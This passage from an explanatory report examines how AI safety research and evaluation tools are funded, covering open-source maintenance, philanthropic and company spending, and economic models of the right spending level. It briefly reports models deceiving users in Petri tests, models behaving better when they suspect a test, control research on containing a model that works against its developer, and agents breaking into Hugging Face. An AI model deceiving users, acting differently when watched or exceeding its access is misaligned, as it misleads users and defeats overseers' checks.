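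Two donors who supported the project through Manifund, a website for charitable grants, thought a larger funder should take over. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, gave $10,000 and thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave the last $20,000.

By late 2026, another London non-profit, Generality Labs, maintained the collection. Its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) states that only approved contributors may now submit code, though others can report a fault and upload the logs that demonstrate it. This saves reviewing time but reduces the free labour that open projects hope to attract.

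Maintenance earns little professional credit. Researchers who build a new benchmark can get a paper, citations and perhaps a job from it, while the person who repairs it two years later gets none of these. Arcadia observed that the people who first write tests have too little incentive to check their code thoroughly, let alone prepare it for high-stakes use such as testing a model before release.

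Some engineers work on these tools without pay. In *3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect*, Duong reported that he had planned to work on Inspect and related projects for two months but worked for seven, five of them unpaid. The projects accepted 56 of his changes in that time, and Meridian Labs based parts of two packages on his code. He also helps to maintain SAELens and Neuronpedia. He had received $10,000 a month for the first two months and was asking for another $10,000, while a comparable industry salary would have been about $15,000 a month. Short grants like these can keep a willing person working, but they are a poor way to fund software that government testers rely on.

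### Heartbleed and the funds that followed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts much of the traffic between browsers and websites. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed. The encryption protocol lets a computer check that a connection is still open by sending a short message and asking for it back. OpenSSL did not check that the message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and the internet company Netcraft estimated that about half a million websites were vulnerable.

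Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's finances, wrote soon afterwards that the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time. It earned much more from consulting, but those clients paid for the features they wanted, and nobody paid for a general review of the code. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars relied on OpenSSL, and almost all had been free riding.

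Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, for a total of nearly $4 million. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported an outside audit of the code. The OpenSSL project later published a security policy and a release schedule, and began to have a second developer review each change.

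Later efforts were larger. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) began in 2020 and absorbed the earlier initiative. In 2022, after a severe flaw was found in Log4j, a widely used logging library maintained by volunteers, OpenSSF drew up a two-year plan that would cost about $150 million. Companies initially pledged about $30 million. Microsoft and Google also started Alpha-Omega that year with $5 million. Alpha-Omega has paid for security work at important projects, including $300,000 for Node.js and a full-time security engineer at the Python Software Foundation, and has supported automated searches for flaws across thousands of smaller projects.

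These funds clearly paid for work that had not been happening. It is harder to say how many attacks they prevented, because nobody knows which flaws would otherwise have survived, and Heartbleed also brought OpenSSL volunteers and scrutiny that the funds did not pay for. Funding also remained patchy. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small compression library found in many Linux systems. Whoever planted it had spent about two years winning the trust of the library's sole maintainer, who was struggling to keep up with the work.

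Inspect is much better funded than OpenSSL was in 2014, but it also depends on a few people. In an undated Ecosyste.ms snapshot, the fifteen most active accounts had proposed 1,316 changes, and 1,000 of those came from three accounts. Two of the three appear to belong to Allaire.

Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, exposed companies' own customers and secrets, which gave them a direct reason to pay for repairs. AI developers have less reason to pay for safety tools, because if a broken test wrongly shows that a model is harmless, they may not notice or lose anything. Waiting for a crisis to bring in funding would therefore work less well for safety tools than it did for OpenSSL.

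### OpenAI's billion dollars

In September 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion to help organisations with small security budgets defend themselves against cyberattacks. The recipients include water companies, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and the maintainers of open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the money covers subsidised access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships, and OpenAI aims for recipients to use it within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* calls it "credit against OpenAI's own products".

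These credits may be valuable, since a small water company could use them to find and repair weaknesses it would otherwise have missed. But they are a private good that OpenAI is giving away, because computing time that one utility uses is not available to another, and OpenAI decides who gets access. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither eligibility nor model access. Recipients cannot copy the model, examine how it works or keep using it free after their credits run out. Osprey's users can copy and examine the tool, and could keep using it free even if ROOST closed.

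OpenAI's $1 billion in credits is also hard to compare with a grant. If OpenAI counts the credits at its normal prices, they will presumably cost it less than that to provide. Some recipients may also become paying customers. The following week, OpenAI offered verified government bodies its standard cyber-defence service at half price.

Some of the benefits will be public. If an open-source maintainer uses the credits to repair a widely used library, everyone who installs the new version is safer. OpenAI has also published the design of its system for finding and fixing flaws, which other defenders can adapt. But most of the billion pays for the use of an existing product, so it should not all be counted as spending on shared safety research.

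### Do free tools favour their sponsors?

A company that gives away a safety test could design it to favour its own models. The UK AI Security Institute sells no models, and the documentation for its *Inspect* tool shows the same test running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral and others. Anthropic's Petri is a better case for checking this concern, because Anthropic's models were among those tested and also helped to grade the results.

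When Anthropic launched Petri, it tried to limit this problem by using five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as both auditors and judges. It tested all 25 auditor-judge pairings on 14 models and reported "slight evidence" that some judges favoured their own family. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used Anthropic and OpenAI models as auditors, and the same models plus a Google model as judges. One Anthropic model and one OpenAI model again had the best results.

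That pattern could mean that the auditors favoured related models, or that those companies' models behaved better. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to risks to children, tried to separate the two explanations by controlling statistically for how strict each judge was and how good each model's answers were. Judges were still modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family.

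*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such preference when judges had to follow a detailed marking scheme. GPT-5.6 Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Sonnet 5 judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.864. If each judge had favoured its own family, Sonnet 5 judges would have preferred Sonnet 5's answers by the wider margin, but their margin was narrower. The study used only one model from each family, and a marking scheme may not always prevent family preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues that found it in this kind of marking too.

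The bias therefore seems real in some settings but small, and using judges from several developers should reduce it. A developer with no model among the judges has more reason to complain. In the first Petri test, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had high scores for deceiving users, and neither company had a judge on the panel. But Google had a judge on the panel, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for deceiving users without being prompted to.

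One of Anthropic's changes to Petri probably removed an advantage its own models had. Models sometimes behave better when they realise they are being tested. This may have raised Claude's scores, because recent Claude models say they suspect a test much more often than Google's models do. The second version of Petri made the scenarios more realistic, which cut the rate at which Claude models voiced this suspicion by a median of 47 per cent.

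A sponsor can influence which behaviour a test looks for. Anthropic wrote Petri's original scenarios and its 36 default scoring categories, including one for "misaligned behavior" that it admits is subjective. It calls these examples and encourages researchers to replace them, which the licence allows. But writing good scenarios takes time, so many users will probably keep the defaults. Anthropic said it gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that the industry would see the tool's results as neutral. Meridian will make future decisions about Petri, but it still has to find people with the time to review the choices it inherited.

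## How much is spent on AI safety research, and how much would be worth spending?

No organisation publishes a full account of what the world spends on AI safety research. Charities disclose most of their grants, governments announce programmes that mix safety with other aims, and companies reveal very little. A reasonable guess for 2026 is a few billion dollars for safety work of all kinds, including an unknown amount for research.

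### Philanthropy, companies and governments

Philanthropic money is the easiest to count. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest for people seeking or giving grants, listed eleven funders in August 2026. Its figures add up to about $550 million given in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Nearly three-quarters of the 2025 money came from one funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

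The 2026 total is partly a projection, because the compiler estimated one large funder's figure by doubling the money it moved in the first half of the year. The total counts some dollars twice, because one fund on the list gives to another, and it omits some private grants. The money also pays for much besides research, including policy work, training courses and, at the OpenAI Foundation, projects on biosecurity and young people.

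Companies probably spend a comparable amount, but outsiders have to estimate it. Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale does not disclose its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic reported elsewhere that, in a sample week in July 2026, safety took 6 per cent of its computing for AI research and development, and 12 per cent of the computing for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

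The filing allows a rough conversion into dollars. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), used it to estimate that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year. Six per cent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million in six months, excluding salaries. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the sample week may have been unusual, "internal use" includes employees using Claude for ordinary work, and Anthropic itself decided which projects to call safety.

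Even so, the figure is a long way from older estimates of company spending, which mainly counted staff. Stephen McAleese made one in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an Effective Altruism Forum post last revised in January 2025. He guessed the size of the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, multiplied by a typical salary, and doubled the result to cover offices, benefits and other costs. This gave a total of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought it was probably too low, because large companies spend much more on computing than the non-profits from which he took his multiplier. The companies have also grown a great deal since he collected his staff numbers.

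The main difficulty in estimating public spending is deciding what to include. The £100 million that the British government announced in 2023 for an AI taskforce was also meant for communication, international coordination and regulation. An American National Science Foundation programme on safe AI was worth $20 million over two years, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so adding public and philanthropic totals would count that $5 million twice. McAleese put the yearly contribution of academic research outside the usual philanthropic funding at between $220,000 and $64 million. The low figure includes only academics who work explicitly on risks from advanced AI, while the high one counts part of a much larger body of work on subjects such as robustness. He settled on about $1 million, or $11 million in a year with a National Science Foundation grant. A public total for 2026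 would require the same choice about what to include, with larger budgets for both the work that clearly counts and the work that might not.

Counting people instead of money doesn't avoid the problem. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical safety in 2025 and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If each technical researcher cost $400,000 a year, an illustrative figure, the 600 would cost $240 million, excluding large-scale computing. One reader objected that the count of non-technical staff included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The author agreed to add more companies and said he had guessed the fraction of each organisation's staff who worked on safety.

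### The $100 million figure

People who argue that AI safety is neglected often put worldwide spending in 2024 at about $100 million. For example, a forum post by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), gives a figure of "just over $100m" without citing a source.

The figure most likely comes from McAleese's chart of grants by the major AI safety funds, which he extended to 2024 in his last revision, though nothing in the later post confirms this. He puts grants from the three largest funds at about $80 million in 2023 and found that the yearly total had grown by an average of about $13 million a year, so a figure near $100 million for 2024 would fit that trend. He also lists earlier estimates of $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019.

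If that is the origin of the number, its meaning has since changed. McAleese added up philanthropic grants for work on existential and similarly severe risks. His chart left out spending by companies, most academic grants and smaller donors, and he warned that it was conservative for that reason. $100 million is a plausible estimate of what the main charities gave, but it is too low for what the world spent on AI safety in 2024, and by 2026 it was also badly out of date.

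### Jones's calculation

The best-known attempt to estimate how much would be worth spending is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large, so he asks how much spending the same reasoning would justify.

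In his model, a typical person has an income, spends part of it on lowering the risk of extinction and consumes the rest. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. If the person survives it, the rest of life follows. The best level of spending is the one at which the last dollar costs as much in enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life. Rearranging that condition gives

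s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so that the left side is spending relative to consumption. On the right, η is the effectiveness of spending, defined as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The risk that remains is δ, and v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 180. Jones takes 1 per cent as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. He proposes 0.01 as a cautious lower bound for effectiveness, meaning that 1 per cent more spending would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8 per cent of GDP.

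This quick version treats effectiveness as fixed. In the full model it depends on how much people already spend, because risk falls steeply at first and then levels off as spending rises. In the baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 per cent if nobody does anything and that no amount of money could remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75 per cent. With the danger ten years away, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. At that point effectiveness is 0.275, far above the cautious 0.01, which is the main reason the answer is so much larger than 1.8 per cent. The value of life is about 103 rather than 180, because the person is ten years older when the danger arrives, discounts the future and has less to consume in the meantime.

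Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
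| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Because nobody knows the right values, he also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random. Over 10 million runs, the initial risk varied between 0 and 2 per cent and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The share of the risk that could be removed ranged from none to all, and the effectiveness of spending ranged from zero to almost complete. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of runs, because the risk was small, or hard to reduce, or both, and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of runs. These results place no value on future generations, and including one raises the average to 18.4 per cent.

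### Does the calculation hold up?

The large percentages are too high by a simple comparison of cost and benefit. Under the baseline assumptions, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 for each American, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 a person at $10 million a life. The recommended programme of 15.8 per cent a year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. In a simpler calculation in his introduction, Jones suggests that removing a 1 per cent risk altogether might justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year for ten to twenty years, before any allowance for the spending being only partly effective. The recommended programme takes a larger share of income each year to remove a third of the risk.

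The problem appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model's spending period lasts ten years, so the cost falls on ten years' income, but the value of life is measured in single years of consumption (about 120 after adjusting for age and discounting) instead of ten-year blocks (about 12). This makes mitigation look ten times too valuable relative to its cost. With the units matched, the quick version gives 0.18 per cent of GDP a year for a ten-year programme. In the full model, the first dollar spent under the baseline assumptions returns about 42 cents, so the optimal level of spending is zero. By a rough calculation, it would also be zero in most of the simulated runs.

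Spending can still be justified after the correction, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than in the baseline. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile in the corrected model once the initial risk passes about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, optimal spending is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, so 5 per cent is not an unusual estimate. In the abstract of the published book chapter, Jones still concludes that at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he considered.

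The effectiveness of spending matters at least as much as the size of the risk, but Jones had no data on it, so he assumed a baseline and a wide range around it. His curve is also almost straight at low levels of spending, which means it treats the hundredth billion dollars as almost as productive as the first. That assumption could easily be wrong in a field with only about 600 technical researchers.

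The $1.8 billion of philanthropic money expected in 2026 would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in two million, counting American lives alone. This values the lives of about 340 million Americans at $10 million each, or $3.4 quadrillion in total. Under Jones's baseline curve, the money would lower the chance by only about one in five million, so present spending is worthwhile if early money does two or three times better than he assumed. It might do far better than that, or it might do nothing, and we can't tell which from a formula for the whole economy.

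The formula also does not show how much of the spending should go to research. "Mitigation" in the model is anything that reduces the risk, including regulation, monitoring or delaying a dangerous product. Most of the 4 per cent of GDP in the Covid comparison was lost business, and the nearest equivalent in AI would be slower deployment. A country could accept all of Jones's numbers and still spend almost all of the money on things other than research. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

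A high value for the whole programme does not show that the next grant is a good one. A funder choosing between proposals needs to know what an extra million dollars would add, and that depends on whether good researchers and projects are waiting for it. Impatient_Longtermist skipped this step when he compared Jones's results with the $100 million figure and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety. His figures are also inconsistent. He puts 1 per cent of American GDP at $290 billion, which would make 8 per cent about $2.3 trillion, but he gives $1.5 trillion. Even the $290 billion is only about 160 times the philanthropic money expected in 2026, and counting company and government spending would lower that multiple further.

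A reader called Midtermist12 replied to the post with a different criticism. Charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives, do so for about $5,000 each. If Jones would pay up to $10 million, the same money would save about 2,000 times as many people through global health. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought that Jones was trying to persuade American policymakers by using their own standard methods. On that view the lives are American and the horizon is twenty years, as in an ordinary government cost-benefit study. (The post and the criticism both carry a note that AI helped to write them.)

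The reply is fair but limited. The criticism also compares two different things, since $10 million is the most the government would pay to save a life and $5,000 is what saving one costs. If a safety grant lowered the risk cheaply enough, it could save lives in expectation for much less than $5,000 each. But the comparison exposes a weakness in the case for philanthropic funding. A government that already spends millions of dollars per life on road safety has good reason to apply the same standard to AI. A donor who can spend anywhere in the world has cheaper ways to save lives, and to choose AI safety must either believe that the grants are very effective or care a great deal about future generations.

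### What share should companies spend?

Most proposals aimed at developers name a share of the budget rather than put a value on lives. The most ambitious came in 2024 from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and a group of colleagues. They called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*), but the call was not binding. Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the safety-minded developer, reported less than a fifth of that share for one week in July, although its figure covers only computing and may use a narrower definition.

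OpenAI had made a firmer promise in 2023, when it pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. It disbanded the team in charge of that work in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said as he left that the team had struggled to get computing power. Even if kept, the pledge would have covered a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more, because it was based on what the company had in 2023.

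The newest proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The group suggests that the American government require each frontier developer to use a minimum share of its computing for safety research and publish the results. A developer could also meet the requirement by donating computing to outside non-profits. The minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all to make their models more capable, and rise to about 25 per cent if the rule worked. The group describes its ideas as tentative, and no government has adopted them.

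The publication requirement is mainly meant to make the rule enforceable, because a regulator would have trouble telling safety research from capability research. If a company had to publish all the work it did with its safety allocation, it would gain little by using the allocation to improve its products, because its competitors would get the improvements free. The rule would therefore push companies towards shared research, which spillovers discourage. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company that has to publish its code may keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments, which makes the findings less relevant to the systems people use.

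These percentages are hard to compare because each is a share of something different. Applying them to Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 puts them on one scale:

| Rule | Applied to | Amount over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sample week, 6% | Computing for research, training and internal use | $0.36 billion |
| AI Futures Project, starting minimum of 5% | All computing | $0.45 billion |
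| Bengio and colleagues, one third | Computing for research, training and internal use | $1.98 billion |
| AI Futures Project, later minimum of 25% | All computing | $2.24 billion |

On this measure, the demands for a third and for 25 per cent come to nearly the same amount, about six times what Anthropic appears to have been spending. The starting minimum is only slightly above Anthropic's apparent spending. The table leaves out salaries, which would count towards a research budget but not towards a computing quota.

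Neither Bengio's group nor the AI Futures Project derived its percentage from an estimate of what the research would achieve. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, comes closer with a model of a single regulated developer. The developer starts with 50 per cent of its computing in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research (an assumption, not a measurement) and 45 per cent serving customers. Capabilities then advance very fast for about 18 months. The regulator may move computing from customers to safety research as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received in that time. Using the extra computing early, when its findings can protect everything that follows, lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. In a milder scenario, the probability falls from 25 to 14 per cent.

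Those gains are very large for about two months' worth of customer services, but they depend on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, just as Jones's results depend on his own guess. Gan's more useful finding may be that customers lose less if the computing comes from capability research than from their own services, provided the developer already devotes about 64 per cent or more of its computing to capability research. Taking it from capability research delays better models, whereas taking it from customers reduces their services now. In one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 per cent of computing spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. If that developer is typical, and most of the 73 per cent is capability research, the public would lose less if a company met a minimum safety share by slowing its next model than by serving fewer customers.

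## What can philanthropic money do, and where does it fall short?

Arrow thought that research needed a funder not governed by profit and loss, and a charitable foundation fits that description as well as a government does. A foundation doesn't have to capture any of the value of the research it funds, so it can pay for a method, ask the researchers to publish it and let every developer use it for free. Philanthropy is limited by how few donors there are, where their money comes from and how little computing it buys.

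### How the money reaches researchers

In an open call, a foundation publishes a list of topics and anyone may apply. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, set aside about $40 million for an open call on technical safety research in 2025. The call listed 21 areas and asked for initial applications of no more than 300 words. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 projects that year.

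Foundations also make large grants to institutes, which can then hire staff and change direction without applying again for each experiment. Fellowships pay people to enter the field, usually for a few months under an experienced mentor. Some donors give computing capacity instead of money. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and his wife Lori donate it to scientists and universities, according to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026).

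In regranting, a donor gives a budget to someone who knows the field and lets that person choose the projects. This suits small, early grants to projects that a large foundation's staff may never hear about.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025, most of them for work on AI. Its method is more elaborate. Several recommenders each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do for every applicant at every level of funding. A computer program then allocates each recommender's budget a little at a time, giving the next dollars to the applicant for whom that recommender thinks they would do the most good, counting what the others have already given.

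Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar to an interpretability group is worth 10 points, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $500,000. For a testing group, the value starts at 6 points and reaches zero at $300,000. With $300,000 to spend, the program gives $250,000 to the interpretability group and $50,000 to the testing group, because another dollar would then be worth 5 points at either. If someone else had already given the interpretability group $100,000, the program would give it $200,000 and the testing group $100,000. The donors decide how much money to allocate to each recommender, so they keep control but delegate most of the judgement.

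### The OpenAI Foundation's billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is now on paper the richest charity in the United States. In March 2026 it promised to give away $1 billion, as Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. Most of this money is for things other than AI safety, though people sometimes describe the whole sum as AI safety funding. Taylor, the foundation's chair, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest "at least $1 billion" over the following year in four fields: life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes.

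AI resilience is the only one of the OpenAI Foundation's four funding areas that includes AI safety research. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the programme, divided it in *Resilience in the age of AI* into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. He wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants across these four subjects. Inside Philanthropy gives the opening sums for life sciences and the economic programme, and the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) gives the sum for community groups.

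| Programme | Sum announced | Includes AI safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic futures | $250 million | No |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | Partly |
| Life sciences and curing diseases | $100 million | No |
| Community non-profits, 2026 | $50 million | No |

These sums come to about $530 million. The foundation has not published how much of the $130 million goes to model safety. If the four areas divided it equally, model safety would get about $33 million, or 3 per cent of the billion. Even if model safety got the whole $130 million, its share would be 13 per cent, though later grants could raise it.

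The OpenAI Foundation has been slow to name the groups it supports in this programme. Zaremba promised the details "soon", but in late September his essay was still the latest news on AI resilience on the foundation's home page. By contrast, on 1 October the foundation named all 163 community groups that were to share $50 million. By December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which does not break down the total by programme.

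The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million in grants to 208 community organisations that December, which leaves almost nothing for safety research. In 2024, before the restructuring that made it rich, the non-profit gave away only $7.5 million, but most of that went to AI safety research, according to a brief news summary, AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*. The largest grant was $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, which developers and charities had set up together.

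Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but he now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". Better air filters and disease surveillance, for example, would protect people whichever company's model a terrorist had used, and would also help against natural epidemics. Companies undersupply these defences for the same reasons that they undersupply safety research. But the defences don't make any AI system safer, so they don't belong in a total of AI safety spending.

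### What donors can do more easily than companies

Redwood Research, a non-profit in California, shows what early, patient funding can achieve. It did much of the founding work on control, which means containing a model that works against its developer. Coefficient Giving has been funding such research outside AI companies. Delaney and colleagues expected the companies to take it up once outsiders had shown that it worked.

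Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. A company can hire investigators after an accident, but it can't quickly create a group that has spent years studying how models misbehave and doesn't rely on the company for income.

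Donors can also move quickly. A foundation with one main donor doesn't need a legislature's approval, and a regrantor can approve a few months' salary within days. Donors can accept that most of their bets will fail, which is harder to defend for a manager answering for a product budget or an official answering to auditors. This matters most for theory and for odd ideas with no obvious customer. OpenAI has made a similar argument about its own position, saying that developers are well placed to do alignment work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while independent exploratory research can "expand the space of ideas".

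Foundations can act quickly and tolerate failure, but this doesn't guarantee good choices. A foundation that backs the wrong idea faces little market pressure to change course, and its grantees have good reason not to complain. These strengths can also become excuses for careless grants, and outsiders can seldom tell a careless grant from a reasonable risk until years later.

### A few donors who know each other

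Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the philanthropic money counted for 2025. If its staff think a line of research is hopeless, researchers in that line have few other funders to approach. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, withdrew from several fields, including the study of whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. Groups in those fields lost their main donor at the same time, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of any one project.

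The other large funders are less varied than their number suggests. They often consult the same experts, and people move between them. For example, Taylor announced that the OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences was coming from Coefficient Giving. Shared judgement is fine if it is right, but funders who agree because they have read the same arguments are a weaker check on mistakes than funders who reached the same view independently.

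Coefficient Giving now advises many donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and gave this as a reason for dropping the name Open Philanthropy in late 2025. Bringing in more donors would make the money less dependent on one couple, but it would do less to add variety of judgement, because the same staff would still recommend the grants.

### Money that rises and falls with AI

Much of the wealth behind AI safety philanthropy comes from AI itself. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's assets are OpenAI equity or rights to OpenAI shares. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation started that year with about $14 million on hand.

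More philanthropic money may be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in September 2026 that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan reports that he presented this as a projection that depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. If 5 per cent of the money went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than all the philanthropic money expected for the field in 2026.

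The forecast soon looked less secure. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had delayed its public listing and was raising money at a valuation below the $1.4 trillion it had sought. Possible buyers of Anthropic shares were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, down from $1.5 trillion, according to Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026). Both companies were still worth far more than a year earlier. But a foundation can't pay salaries with shares it can't sell, and an institute that hires in expectation of a listing may have to let people go if the listing is delayed.

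AI safety research has lost a major funder before. In 2022 the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up the Future Fund, which committed more than $130 million in its first months, much of it to work on AI and other threats to humanity's future. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, some researchers never received money they had planned around, and others worried that the bankruptcy lawyers would demand repayment.

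A reasonable argument for donors to hold AI shares is that if AI advances quickly, the danger is greater and the shares are worth more, so donors have the most to spend when it is most needed. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls this mission hedging. It works less well if share prices fall because companies have overspent on data centres, since donors would have less to spend and the models already built would be no safer.

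The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI also gives it something to lose from the research it funds. Suppose a grantee discovered a fault so serious that it took 1 per cent off OpenAI's value of $1.25 trillion. If the foundation still owned the roughly 26 per cent it held in October 2025, it would lose about $3.25 billion, more than three times what it promised to give away in a year. New investors have probably reduced its share, so the loss would be somewhat smaller. The foundation's directors might support the research regardless, and they have a legal duty to the charity's mission. But they would have to act against a very large financial interest, and Inside Philanthropy notes that most of them also sit on the company's board.

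Critics have focused on this overlap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring only with oversight conditions, and acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. OpenAI did not respond to the Chronicle's questions. The foundation does let the community groups it supports choose any company's tools or none, and in September 2026 it added Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, to its board. Outsiders would learn more about the foundation's independence if it published its safety grants, with the terms on which grantees may criticise OpenAI, than they can from either of these steps.

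Foundations whose wealth is unconnected to AI would avoid the problem. A few have contributed, including the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which helped to pay for the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Their contributions have been small by comparison.

### What a grant can't buy

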